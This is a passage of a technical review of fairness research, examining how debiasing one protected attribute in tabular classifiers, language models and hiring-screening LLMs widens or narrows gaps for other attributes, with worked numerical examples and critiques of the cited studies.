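| Disparate Impact Remover | Adjusts features but keeps the ranking within each group | 54.2 | 1.7 | 68.3 |
| FairMask | Replaces the attribute with a guess from other features | 50.0 | 18.3 | 93.3 |
| Reweighting | Weights training examples by group and outcome | 49.2 | 2.5 | 90.0 |
| Calibrated Equalized Odds | Changes some decisions to even out error rates, using calibrated scores | 37.5 | 4.2 | 61.7 |
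| MAAT | Combines models trained for accuracy and for fairness | 29.2 | 4.2 | 98.3 |
| Equalized Odds Processing | Changes some decisions to even out error rates | 22.5 | 3.3 | 85.0 |

If a treatment had no effect on the other attribute, chance alone would still widen the average gap about half the time, so the average of 57.5% is weaker evidence of harm than clear losses are. Clear losses occurred in 29.1% of scenarios on average, and the first five methods in the table account for about nine in ten of them. MAAT and Equalized Odds Processing narrowed the untreated gap far more often than they widened it.

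### Why the untreated gap grows

Fair-SMOTE adds synthetic people until each combination of gender and outcome is equally common. It builds them from real people in the group it is enlarging, so that group's racial make-up stays roughly the same. Suppose the data contain 50 men with high incomes, 50 men with low incomes and 50 women with low incomes, and half of each group is white. There are also 10 women with high incomes, 9 of them white. Before Fair-SMOTE runs, high incomes are slightly more common among white people (34 of 84, or 40.5%) than among non-white people (26 of 76, or 34.2%).

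To balance the data, the method adds 40 women with high incomes, about 36 of them white. Now 70 of 120 white people (58.3%) have high incomes, compared with 30 of 80 non-white people (37.5%). This removes the gender gap in the training data but widens the race gap from 6.3 to 20.8 percentage points.

Reject Option Classification causes harm after training, when it changes only the decisions the classifier is least sure of. Chen and colleagues point out that these tend to concern people with one advantage and one disadvantage, such as non-white men and white women. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of creditworthy applicants in each combined group and approves the following percentages of them.

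| | White men | Non-white men | White women | Non-white women | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 90 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Only uncertain decisions changed | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Changes spread over all groups | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 20 |

Approving more white women and fewer non-white men closes the gender gap but doubles the race gap. A method that penalises the gender gap during training can have the same effect. Both treatments in the table bring the gender gap to zero and change the same number of decisions, so the penalty does not favour the one with the smaller race gap. Errors can shift to any group that the penalty does not cover.

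### Whether correlation predicts the side effect

The correlation between two attributes should help determine whether fixing one narrows or widens the gap in the other. Suppose a treatment raises every woman's chance of approval by 10 percentage points. If women make up 55% of non-white applicants and 45% of white applicants, approval rises by 5.5 points for non-white applicants and 4.5 for white applicants, so a race gap that favours white applicants shrinks by one point. If the two shares were swapped, the gap would grow by one point.

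Chen and colleagues tested this idea by coding the privileged group as 1 and the other group as 0 for each attribute, so a positive correlation means the privileges tend to occur together. The last two columns give the percentage of scenarios in which fairness decreased for the untreated attribute.

| Dataset | Correlation between attributes | Sex treated | Race or age treated |
|---|---|---|---|
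| Adult | 0.101 | 44.7 | 56.8 |
| Compas | 0.068 | 40.9 | 33.3 |
| Mep15 | −0.015 | 74.2 | 64.4 |
| Mep16 | −0.016 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| Default | −0.069 | 84.1 | 76.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the more positive the correlation between attributes, the less often methods harm the untreated one. Over the ten combinations of dataset and treated attribute, the rank correlation between that correlation and the frequency of harm is −0.640, which is statistically significant.

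This is weak evidence, because there are only five datasets and each is counted twice with the same correlation. Averaging the two percentages for each dataset gives a rank correlation of −0.5, and five unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least that strong about 45% of the time. Mep15 and Mep16 have nearly identical correlations, but losses occurred in 69% of scenarios on one and 50% on the other.

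All five correlations are also tiny. In the example with shares of 55% and 45%, the correlation is 0.1, about equal to the strongest in the table, and a 10-point boost for women moved the race gap by only one point. Correlation may well determine the direction of this kind of side effect, but the clear losses probably come mostly from how the methods work.

### A quota that hurts the worst-off group

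With stronger correlations, the group that loses can be the one that was already worst off. *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of the most under-represented groups* (Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2021) calls this the debiasing paradox. The paper studies quotas, which amount to giving each group its own cut-off score so that selection rates match.

The model uses coloured shapes, but the same numbers can describe an employer that promotes 2,000 of its 10,000 staff. Ability is distributed identically in every group, but the evaluators mark part-time staff down by 1.5 standard deviations and women up by 0.5. Half the staff are women, and 80% of the women work part-time, compared with 20% of the men. If ability follows a bell curve, the expected numbers of promotions are as follows.

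| Group | Staff | Promoted without a quota | Promoted with a gender quota | Promoted by unbiased evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time women | 1,000 | 496 | 591 | 200 |
| Full-time men | 4,000 | 1,220 | 986 | 800 |
| Part-time women | 4,000 | 262 | 409 | 800 |
| Part-time men | 1,000 | 22 | 14 | 200 |

Without a quota, women get only 758 of the 2,000 promotions, so the employer reserves half for them. But women were behind only because most of them work part-time. The evaluators favour a woman over an equally able man with the same hours. The quota lowers the chance of promotion for all men, including part-time men, whose chance falls from 2.2% to 1.4%. Full-time women already had the best chance, and it rises from 49.6% to 59.1%.

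In this model, the paradox arises when the penalty for part-time work exceeds the bonus for women divided by 1 − 2f, where f is the share of men who work part-time. Here the threshold is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 standard deviations, and the penalty is 1.5. If the penalty were below the threshold, women would appear to be ahead overall, and a quota would move promotions towards men.

The quota does have some benefits. Part-time women gain 147 promotions, while part-time men lose 8. Smirnov and colleagues judge overall fairness by the average real ability of the people selected, which the quota raises slightly, from 1.18 to 1.20 standard deviations above the mean. Unbiased evaluators would achieve 1.40. In other settings the quota lowers this average, for instance when evaluators have no gender bias but penalise part-time work heavily. Separate quotas for the four combinations of gender and working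 hours would remove the paradox, provided the employer knows that working hours matter.

An earlier version of the paper, *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups* (Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2020), also applied quotas to real data. Among employees of the City of Chicago, the correlation between being a man and working full-time was 0.62. A quota for women in the best-paid positions would have further reduced the number of part-time men in those positions, where they were already under-represented.

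They also report that a quota for Russian students from outside large cities would hurt the poorest of those students, the most under-represented group in that data. That cannot be right as described, because a quota that admits more students from smaller cities lowers the cut-off for all of them. The 2021 version omits the real-data cases, so the evidence that quotas can hurt the worst-off group comes from the model.

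### Correlation tuning and its small side effects

*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) found that several methods barely affect the untreated attribute. One is the paper's own method, correlation tuning (CoT), which changes the recorded gender of some people in the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have good credit. CoT randomly picks 20 of the 60 men with good credit and relabels them as women. Now 40 of 80 men and 60 of 120 women have good credit, or 50% of each group, so recorded gender alone no longer predicts credit.

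This version is called CoT-Phi because it brings the phi coefficient, a measure of correlation between two yes-or-no variables, to zero. Other columns may still carry information about gender, so a second version, CoT-Opt, searches for the number of people to relabel that best balances accuracy and decision gaps. Neither version changes anyone's race or credit record, so the relationship between them stays the same. Fair-SMOTE, by contrast, adds whole synthetic people, which can change every relationship in the data.

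The table gives the average change in each gap relative to its original size, in percent. A positive number means that the gap grew.

| Method | Treated: true positive rate | Untreated: selection rate | Untreated: true and false positive rates | Untreated: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | −29.3 | +97.2 | +92.7 | +49.6 |
| FairGenerate | −43.4 | +110.5 | +95.5 | +37.5 |
| LTDD | −3.1 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
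| FairMask | −41.3 | −0.8 | +3.5 | +2.6 |
| MirrorFair | −42.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
| CoT-Phi | −40.6 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| CoT-Opt | −51.0 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Five of the seven methods changed the gaps for untreated attributes by less than 5% on average. Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, which add synthetic people, roughly doubled some of these gaps. LTDD removes the biased parts of features, and MirrorFair combines the model with a second model trained on data with everyone's protected attribute flipped.

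These results look very different from those of Chen and colleagues, even though both teams used the same five datasets. Xiao and colleagues also used the same four kinds of model and added two more. The choice of methods explains part of the difference. Only Fair-SMOTE and FairMask appear in both studies, and the later one omits Meta Fair Classifier and Reject Option Classification, the two methods with the most clear losses.

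Much of the remaining difference between the two studies comes from scoring. Chen and colleagues counted how often a gap grew, however slightly, while Xiao and colleagues averaged how much it changed. Fair-SMOTE does badly on both measures. FairMask widened the gap for the untreated attribute in half of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, but its average change in Xiao and colleagues' study is close to zero, as one would expect if increases and decreases roughly cancel.

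The average can therefore hide harm, so FairMask's near-zero figures don't contradict the clear losses Chen and colleagues found in 18.3% of scenarios. Percentages can also make small changes look large. On Default, logistic regression had a gender gap in selection rate of 3 points, so a 100% increase would add only 3 points. A developer needs to know both how often a gap grows and by how many points.

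### Treating both attributes together

Chen and colleagues advise against treating attributes one after the other, since the second treatment may undo the first. Reweighting for race, for example, disturbs the weights chosen for gender. CoT-Phi is an exception because relabelling people's gender does not change how many people of each race have good credit, so the number to relabel for race is the same whichever attribute comes first. When applied to both attributes in turn, CoT-Phi cut the largest gap in selection rate between groups defined by both attributes by 50.3% on average, compared with 21.3% for FairMask and 3.2% for Fair-SMOTE.

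For the 11 methods in the earlier study, treating two attributes at once reduced accuracy only slightly more than treating one. The table gives average changes relative to the untreated model. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. Chen and colleagues averaged precision, recall and F1 over the two possible outcomes.

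| Measure | One attribute treated | Two attributes treated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −2.1% | −2.4% |
| Precision | −2.3% | −2.4% |
| Recall | +1.3% | +0.5% |
| F1 | −0.8% | −1.7% |
| Correlation between predictions and outcomes | −2.0% | −4.3% |

Chen and colleagues warn that studies reporting only accuracy miss the extra loss in performance, because the loss in F1 doubles when going from one attribute to two. Accuracy is indeed a poor guide on data like Mep15, where a model that predicts "no" for everybody is right 83% of the time. But most of the extra loss in F1 comes from Prejudice Remover, whose F1 fell by 3.4% with one attribute and 10.4% with two. Without it, the average loss grows only from 0.6% to 0.9%.

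They also conclude that fairness goals for different attributes can conflict, and that lawmakers should not expect software to satisfy every goal perfectly. However, the goals do not necessarily conflict just because a method reduces fairness for an attribute it ignores. When applied to both attributes, MAAT, FairMask and Reweighting improved fairness for combined groups in at least 90% of scenarios.

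Kingsman (2021), in *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested directly for a conflict between attributes by generating many candidate models for the Adult data and keeping those that best balanced the goals. At a given accuracy, reducing the gender gap in error rates increased the race gap only slightly, although Kingsman had expected a clear trade-off. Keeping the selection-rate gaps for both gender and race within one point lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 81.4%, almost the same drop as when only the harder of the two attributes was held to that limit.

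Also requiring small gaps in true positive rate lowered accuracy to 69.7%, but this probably overstates how much accuracy has to be lost. A model that predicts a low income for everyone has no gap of either kind and is right 75.2% of the time, so the search missed better solutions.

Treating attributes together also usually helps the people who need it most. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied seven methods to 12 tasks with two attributes each, using tables similar to those in the earlier studies. They ranked the four combined groups by how often each had the favourable outcome in the training data, then counted significant changes in selection rate across the 84 trials.

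| Combined group | Selection rate rose | Selection rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Most favoured | 15 | 41 |
| Second | 23 | 25 |
| Third | 38 | 12 |
| Least favoured | 57 | 4 |

Adversarial Debiasing caused three of the four losses for the least favoured group. On tables, the methods mostly moved favourable decisions from one group to another, unlike the levelling down that Maheshwari and colleagues found on photographs. *Software Fairness Dilemma* also applied MirrorFair only to the two less favoured groups. Those two groups kept their gains and the other two did better than when it was applied to all four, but some gaps between groups were wider. The overall selection rate rose by 8.1 points instead of 6.4, which matters if a bank has a fixed amount to lend.

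Debiasing for one attribute can also help groups defined by a combination of attributes. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. In 160,016 visits to a Boston hospital, the model without debiasing missed an average of 14.2% of admissions across groups defined by both race and gender. Debiasing for race alone reduced errors in these groups more than debiasing for gender alone. Debiasing for both, with race and gender groups kept separate, lowered the miss rate to 13.2%, and debiasing for the combined groups lowered it to 12.5%, with almost no change in overall performance.

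The training goal may explain why this worked so well. Lett and colleagues minimised the highest miss rate of any group while keeping overall accuracy high, rather than penalising the gap between groups. Missing more patients in the groups the model already served well therefore did not help meet the goal.

Results from a single split of the data can mislead. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* reports that debiasing for age narrowed the gap in true positive rate in three of five random runs, widened it in one and left it unchanged in one. On the main test data, the rate for people over 50 rose by 22 points, but the gap grew by nearly 12 points because the rate for people under 30 fell. The effects of combining several methods are also uncertain. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) combined methods for stroke prediction and found that some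 combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others made matters worse.

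## Language models: training against gender bias and measuring the rest

Researchers usually check a language model for bias with a fixed set of questions or sentences, because they can't test everything people might ask it. Training three small models on questions about gender improved their answers about most other attributes, including age, but made them guess more often about people's physical appearance. In another set of experiments, methods for reducing bias often failed even on the attribute they targeted. Only a few experiments have combined methods for several attributes, and whether the combination seems to help can depend on how researchers measure bias.

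### Training on 3,847 questions about gender

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 8 billion weights each: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their questions came from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which has 58,492 multiple-choice questions on nine attributes. Half are ambiguous, meaning the text does not contain the answer. In one, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model is asked who is a good preschool teacher. The right answer is "Not answerable". In the disambiguated version, the right answer is the male teacher, because the text adds that the parents chose him for his longer experience and that the female teacher had many bad reviews.

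The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers. Paraschou and colleagues turned each question into two pairs, setting the right answer against each of the wrong ones. For the ambiguous question above, a model learned to prefer "Not answerable" to either teacher. For the disambiguated version, it learned to prefer the male teacher both to the female teacher and to "Not answerable". For each pair, training lowers

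−log σ(β [log(π(right) / π₀(right)) − log(π(wrong) / π₀(wrong))]),

where π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and here β was 0.1.

Paraschou and colleagues tested the models on 961 gender questions kept out of training and on every question about the other attributes. They treated questions about transgender people as a separate attribute. The table gives accuracy in percent, before → after training. Qwen's published starting accuracies for ambiguous questions on transgender identity and sexual orientation contradict its other accuracies, so the table uses figures calculated from those others instead.

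| Attribute | Mistral, ambiguous | Llama, ambiguous | Qwen, ambiguous | Mistral, disambiguated | Llama, disambiguated | Qwen, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (held-out questions) | 88.6 → 99.4 | 69.6 → 89.4 | 99.4 → 100 | 59.8 → 89.4 | 87.3 → 97.9 | 88.8 → 96.9 |
| Transgender identity | 89.0 → 93.5 | 66.4 → 70.4 | 96.3 → 97.0 | 56.2 → 79.6 | 78.0 → 97.0 | 70.4 → 73.6 |
| Age | 74.6 → 76.6 | 42.1 → 48.4 | 69.4 → 77.8 | 56.2 → 79.8 | 86.5 → 96.2 | 90.7 → 94.0 |
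| Disability status | 76.9 → 79.1 | 50.8 → 46.8 | 91.1 → 95.4 | 60.2 → 87.0 | 88.3 → 97.4 | 86.5 → 91.4 |
| Nationality | 89.5 → 93.7 | 65.9 → 69.2 | 89.9 → 93.0 | 65.2 → 85.2 | 95.1 → 99.4 | 84.0 → 86.4 |
| Physical appearance | 88.8 → 77.8 | 57.6 → 43.3 | 88.1 → 85.7 | 47.3 → 72.5 | 67.9 → 88.2 | 66.9 → 75.6 |
| Race or ethnicity | 88.7 → 95.3 | 68.5 → 80.1 | 94.8 → 96.3 | 62.6 → 88.1 | 95.0 → 98.5 | 91.8 → 93.1 |
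| Religion | 88.0 → 89.0 | 74.7 → 77.2 | 87.3 → 90.2 | 55.5 → 79.0 | 76.0 → 93.2 | 78.3 → 85.7 |
| Socioeconomic status | 87.5 → 88.3 | 57.2 → 56.4 | 96.0 → 97.2 | 63.8 → 90.2 | 90.6 → 98.8 | 84.4 → 90.9 |
| Sexual orientation | 92.4 → 92.3 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 94.4 → 94.2 | 47.8 → 80.9 | 86.1 → 98.6 | 85.0 → 92.4 |

They tested each change with McNemar's test, which looks only at questions where a model's answer switched between right and wrong. If b answers became right and c became wrong, the basic statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), which is large when most of the switches go in one direction.

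On disambiguated questions, every change was a significant improvement. On ambiguous questions, the nine attributes other than gender give 27 comparisons across the three models. Accuracy rose significantly in 14, fell significantly in 5 and did not clearly change in 8, so helpful spillover was more common than harmful spillover. On tabular data, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that the gap for the untreated attribute grew in 57.5% of scenarios.

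Three of the five significant falls were for physical appearance, with p below 0.001 in every model. The other two, for disability status (p = 0.011) and sexual orientation (p = 0.003), occurred only in Llama. They are less certain, because 27 tests would give one or two significant results by chance.

Accuracy on age questions rose in all three models and on both kinds of question. The smallest gain was 1.9 points, for Mistral on ambiguous questions (p = 0.024). The published accuracies leave out questions that a model did not answer in the required format, as often happened with Mistral before training. If those questions are counted as wrong, Mistral's accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 66.5% to 75.3% for age but still fell from 85.3% to 77.7% for physical appearance.

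Averaging over ambiguous and disambiguated questions hides this fall. Overall accuracy rose by 14.5 points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen, and accuracy on physical appearance also rose. Llama's accuracy on physical appearance fell by 14.3 points on ambiguous questions but rose by 20.3 on disambiguated ones, an average gain of 3.0. Paraschou and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. This case is simpler, because accuracy moved in opposite directions on the two kinds of question and the average rose because the gain was larger than the loss.

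The published averages also include gender and the questions used for training. On ambiguous questions, the published average gains are 2.8 points for Mistral, 3.7 for Llama and 2.9 for Qwen. Leaving out gender and correcting Qwen's two figures reduces these gains to 1.1, 0.3 and 2.1.

### Wrong guesses and stereotypes

Naming either person in an ambiguous question counts as a mistake, so lower accuracy means more guessing but not necessarily more stereotyping. On ambiguous questions about physical appearance, Mistral named someone in 11% of its answers before training and 22% afterwards. If all of the earlier guesses followed the stereotype but only half of the later ones did, stereotyped answers would have stayed at 11%. Paraschou and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results cannot show whether stereotyping rose.

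The training may have encouraged guessing, because the disambiguated questions rewarded the models for naming a person instead of answering "Not answerable". A stronger tendency to name someone would explain why the models did better on disambiguated questions about physical appearance and worse on ambiguous ones, but not why they guessed less about age.

The gains on other attributes may also have little to do with gender. The models were trained and tested on BBQ questions, so they may simply have learned when such questions call for "Not answerable". Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate learning the content from learning the format. A useful control would be a model trained on questions in the same style that mention no protected attribute, such as which of two cars broke down.

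### Treatments that miss their own target

In an earlier study, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, treated gender, race, religion or profession bias, one at a time, in ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The models came from seven families, including Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They used four techniques:

- Logit steering finds a direction that separates contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then subtracts it from the model's internal state at the second-to-last layer.
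- Activation patching does the same at the last five layers.
- BiasEdit changes some of the weights to make stereotypes and their opposites equally probable.
- Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid the bias, with examples.

They measured the effects with StereoSet, a benchmark that pairs each opening sentence with three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotyped continuation is that he doesn't speak English, the anti-stereotyped one is that he went to college and is a teacher, and the unrelated one is that dogs have funny tails. Three scores summarise which continuations a model finds more probable:

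- The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers at least one of the two meaningful continuations to the unrelated one.
- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50.
- The combined score is ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50. The ideal is 100.

Chand and colleagues ran 160 experiments, one for each combination of model, technique and target bias. The ICAT score for the target bias improved significantly in 20.6% of them. Of the 480 measurements on untreated kinds of bias, 31.5% were significantly worse. The first percentage counts only improvements and the second only declines, so comparing them does not show that the treatments did more harm than good.

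Treating an attribute sometimes lowered the ICAT score for that same attribute. Treating profession lowered ICAT for profession by 3.16 points on average, and treating race lowered ICAT for race by 1.70. Treating race also lowered ICAT for profession by 3.20 points, about as much as treating profession did. This looks more like general damage to the models than a specific link between race and profession.

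ICAT alone cannot show whether a model has become more stereotyped or less coherent, because either change lowers it. Suppose a model has an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60, which gives an ICAT of 72. If LMS drops to 86, ICAT falls to 68.8, although the model is no more stereotyped. If SS rises to 61.8 instead, ICAT falls by almost the same amount.

An incoherent model can appear fair. A model that ranked the three continuations at random would have an LMS of about 67 and an SS of 50, so its ICAT would be 67. A coherent model with an LMS of 90 that preferred the stereotype 65% of the time would have an ICAT of only 63. One of the three largest reductions in stereotyping on an untreated attribute came with a drop in LMS of more than 20%.

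The separate scores suggest that both problems occurred. On average, LMS fell in seven of the ten models, and generally fell more in the smaller ones. SS rose in Gemma 2B and DeepSeek 7B, while Qwen 3B became both more stereotyped and less coherent. BiasEdit lowered SS for its own target in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for prompt debiasing, 42.5% for activation patching and 35% for logit steering. Across all four techniques, SS for the target fell in 78 of 160 runs, about as often as if the treatments had moved it up or down at random.

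The largest spillovers, both good and bad, were on religion. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion as closely tied to other attributes, but they also note that StereoSet has few religion examples. After filtering there were 78, so a changed preference on one example moves the religion SS by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 for race, which had 976 examples.

Removing the wrong features can also increase the bias that the removal was meant to reduce. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to break the internal states of Gemma-2-9B into features that they could switch off one by one. Switching off the features with the most influence on the model's answers reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions. Doing the same for education increased bias in the model's guesses about the education that professions require.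 For education, switching off the features that were most active when a particular level of education came up worked better.

### Combining treatments

Experiments that treat a model for bias on one attribute and measure bias on the others can show spillover. Showing an interaction also requires a version treated for both attributes. Paraschou and colleagues compared no treatment with gender training alone. Chand and colleagues tested separate treatments for four attributes, but did not treat two at once.

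Separate treatments for language models are easy to make. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made a steering vector for each of eight BBQ attributes, including age. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal state, and each one needed only 300 pairs of examples. Used separately, the vectors raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on BBQ by 12.8% on average, compared with 8.9% for prompting and 6.2% for training on the same data. A developer could add several vectors at once, but they may interfere with each other. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), which tested vectors for traits such as warmth and sycophancy, reports that making the vectors perpendicular first does not eliminate interference. It suggests this may be because some of the examples used to build the vectors displayed two traits at once.

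Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *MAFIA*, tested separate and combined treatments, and argue that debiasing for several attributes together exploits a synergy between them. They trained one adapter each for gender, race, religion and profession, using Wikipedia text in which they had swapped words such as "boy" and "girl". They then froze the adapters and trained a fusion layer to mix them for the task of rating how similar two sentences are. The gender gap is the average difference in rating when only the gender mentioned in a sentence changes, and the race gap is the same measure for race.

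The table gives the results for BERT. Task performance is the correlation with human ratings, and "useful fairness" is that correlation multiplied by (1 − the average gap for gender, race and religion). The fourth row shows the additive prediction.

| Version | Task performance | Gender gap | Race gap | Useful fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Gender adapter | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
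| Race adapter | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Gender and race, if the effects added up | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Gender and race, as measured | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| All four adapters | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

Gender and race adapters work badly together when judged by the gaps. The interaction is +0.28 for the gender gap and +0.07 for the race gap, and both gaps are larger than with no treatment. But the interaction for useful fairness is +0.38, which is a benefit. The two measures give opposite results because the single adapters damaged task performance.

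One example shows how that damage can shrink a gap. Jain and colleagues had models rate the similarity, from 0 to 5, between a sentence about a train crash and a sentence about someone flying a plane. BERT's score was 1.25 when the pilot was a man and 1.79 when the pilot was a woman. With the gender adapter, the scores were 3.16 and 3.19, so the gap almost vanished, but both scores are far too high for unrelated sentences. With all four adapters, the scores were 1.35 and 1.45, which are reasonable and fairly even.

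The comparison also cannot isolate an interaction, because only the combined versions have a trainable fusion layer. That layer learns only from the task, so it may recover performance by giving the debiasing adapters less weight. Testing a fusion layer with just one debiasing adapter would show how much of the difference comes from the layer.

The benefit also depended on the combination of adapters. Of the 11 ways to combine two or more in BERT, 7 gave a larger average gap than no treatment. Using all four gave the smallest average gap, 0.07, compared with 0.11 for untreated BERT. But in XLM-R, a multilingual model, using all four raised the gender gap from 0.11 to 0.46. Jain and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of adapters might work better in XLM-R.

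*Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (2022) found that removing gender and religion jointly reduced gender bias more than removing them one after the other in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. On a scale where higher means less gender bias, the score was 0.695 after removing gender alone, 0.654 after removing religion and then gender, and 0.790 after removing both jointly. Removing religion first therefore made the gender removal less effective, which can happen when the directions for two attributes overlap.

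Two more recent examples involve image generators. *EquiSteer* corrects each attribute in turn at every step of generating an image, and treating gender and race in the same run reduced the gender gap about as much as treating gender alone. In *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, a model asked to draw a CEO produced mostly white, middle-aged men, and a single treatment for the shared bias gave a more balanced mix of gender, race and age. This result shows that one treatment can affect three attributes, but detecting an interaction would require a comparison with separate treatments.

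### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Hiring is closer to the decisions that worry regulators. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed race and gender together from three Gemma models and one Mistral model, each with 12 to 27 billion parameters. The models decided whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, based on real résumés to which the researchers had added names suggesting a Black or white woman or man.

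The race gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points when the prompt was simple and included an instruction not to discriminate. Adding details about the employer, such as Meta's description of its company culture, raised the gap to as much as 11 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed similar gaps. The researchers checked the written reasoning behind biased decisions and found no mention of race or gender.

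To remove the two attributes, Karvonen and Marks took these steps at each layer:

1. Average the internal states for texts about each group, in a separate set of artificial examples.
2. Take the difference between the two groups' averages, rescale it, and set its length to 1. This gives a direction u for race and another for gender.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups along each direction.
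4. When the model reads a résumé, move its internal state v to the midpoint along both directions:

v′ = v − (v·u(race) − b(race)) u(race) − (v·u(gender) − b(gender)) u(gender).

This is stacked removal, so it is exact only if the two directions are perpendicular.

The method reduced the race and gender gaps it targeted to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The directions came from texts with explicit cues such as names, but removing those directions also reduced the race gap when the only cue was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 0.5 points in two of the models, by 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

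The removal also changed some models' overall acceptance rates. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's average rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. But if the two groups were equal in size, closing a 12-point race gap entirely by accepting more white candidates would raise the average by only 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would bring the total to 12 points, still less than Gemma's 13.5. Part of Gemma's increase therefore looks like a general shift towards accepting more candidates.

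These results compare removing both attributes with removing neither, so they cannot show whether the two removals interact. Small gaps for race and for gender also don't rule out fairness gerrymandering. Because the résumés vary both attributes, the same experiment could measure outcomes for all four combinations of race and gender. Repeating it with only one direction removed would provide the comparison needed to test for an interaction.

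Outsiders cannot run that experiment on the strongest commercial models because it requires access to their internal states, so audits can measure only the models' decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which covers models up to the current frontier, found that models favouring Black-coded names also tend to favour female-coded names. If the two preferences have a common cause, removing either race or gender information might reduce both, and removing the two together would then achieve less than the sum of the separate effects.

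## Telling an interaction from two effects that add up

An auditor who sees only a model's decisions can still compare how it treats women, older people and older women. Many audits of language models report intersectional bias when a combined group fares worse than each of the broader groups it belongs to. That test is too weak, because two separate penalties that add up are enough to pass it. A stricter test compares the effect on the combined group with the sum of the separate effects. It flags fewer groups, and mostly different ones, but the result depends on the scale of measurement. Researchers also disagree about whether a fairness measure should isolate the difference from that sum.

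The quantity at issue is D, the first section's measure of interaction between groups of people.

### Why added penalties pass the usual test

Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants in four groups, and approves 60% of young men, 50% of young women, 50% of older men and 40% of older women. It approves 45% of all women and 45% of all older people, so older women fare worse than either group as a whole. But their 40% is just the young men's 60% minus 10 points for being women and 10 points for being older, so D is zero.

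*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an audit measures several outcomes at once, a combined effect can likewise be larger than either single effect without any interaction. In its example, a language model rates fictional people for anxiety and depression. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman gets both shifts. On a graph with one axis per trait, the shifts are at right angles, so she is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the Hindu man, further than either of the other two.

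In general, the rule flags a combined group if its excess is positive:

excess = ‖u(both)‖ − max(‖u(woman)‖, ‖u(Muslim)‖),

where u is a group's shift from a reference point, such as the population average, and ‖u‖ is the length of that shift. If the effects add, u(both) is the sum of the other two shifts. Rahul and colleagues prove that the excess is then positive unless the separate shifts point largely in opposite directions. For two shifts of equal length, it is positive whenever the angle between them is less than 120°.

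The rule can also miss a real interaction. Suppose being a woman raises a model's anxiety rating by 3 points and being rich lowers it by 3. Rich women should then get the average rating. If the model rates them 2 points above average, the interaction is 2 points, but the rule does not flag it because 2 is less than 3.

Auditors usually add a significance test, but the common one cannot distinguish an interaction from two effects that add up. It shuffles the identity labels among the people and compares the real excess with the shuffled ones. Shuffling removes the separate effects of gender and religion along with any interaction between them, so a real excess larger than the shuffled ones may show only that gender and religion each matter.

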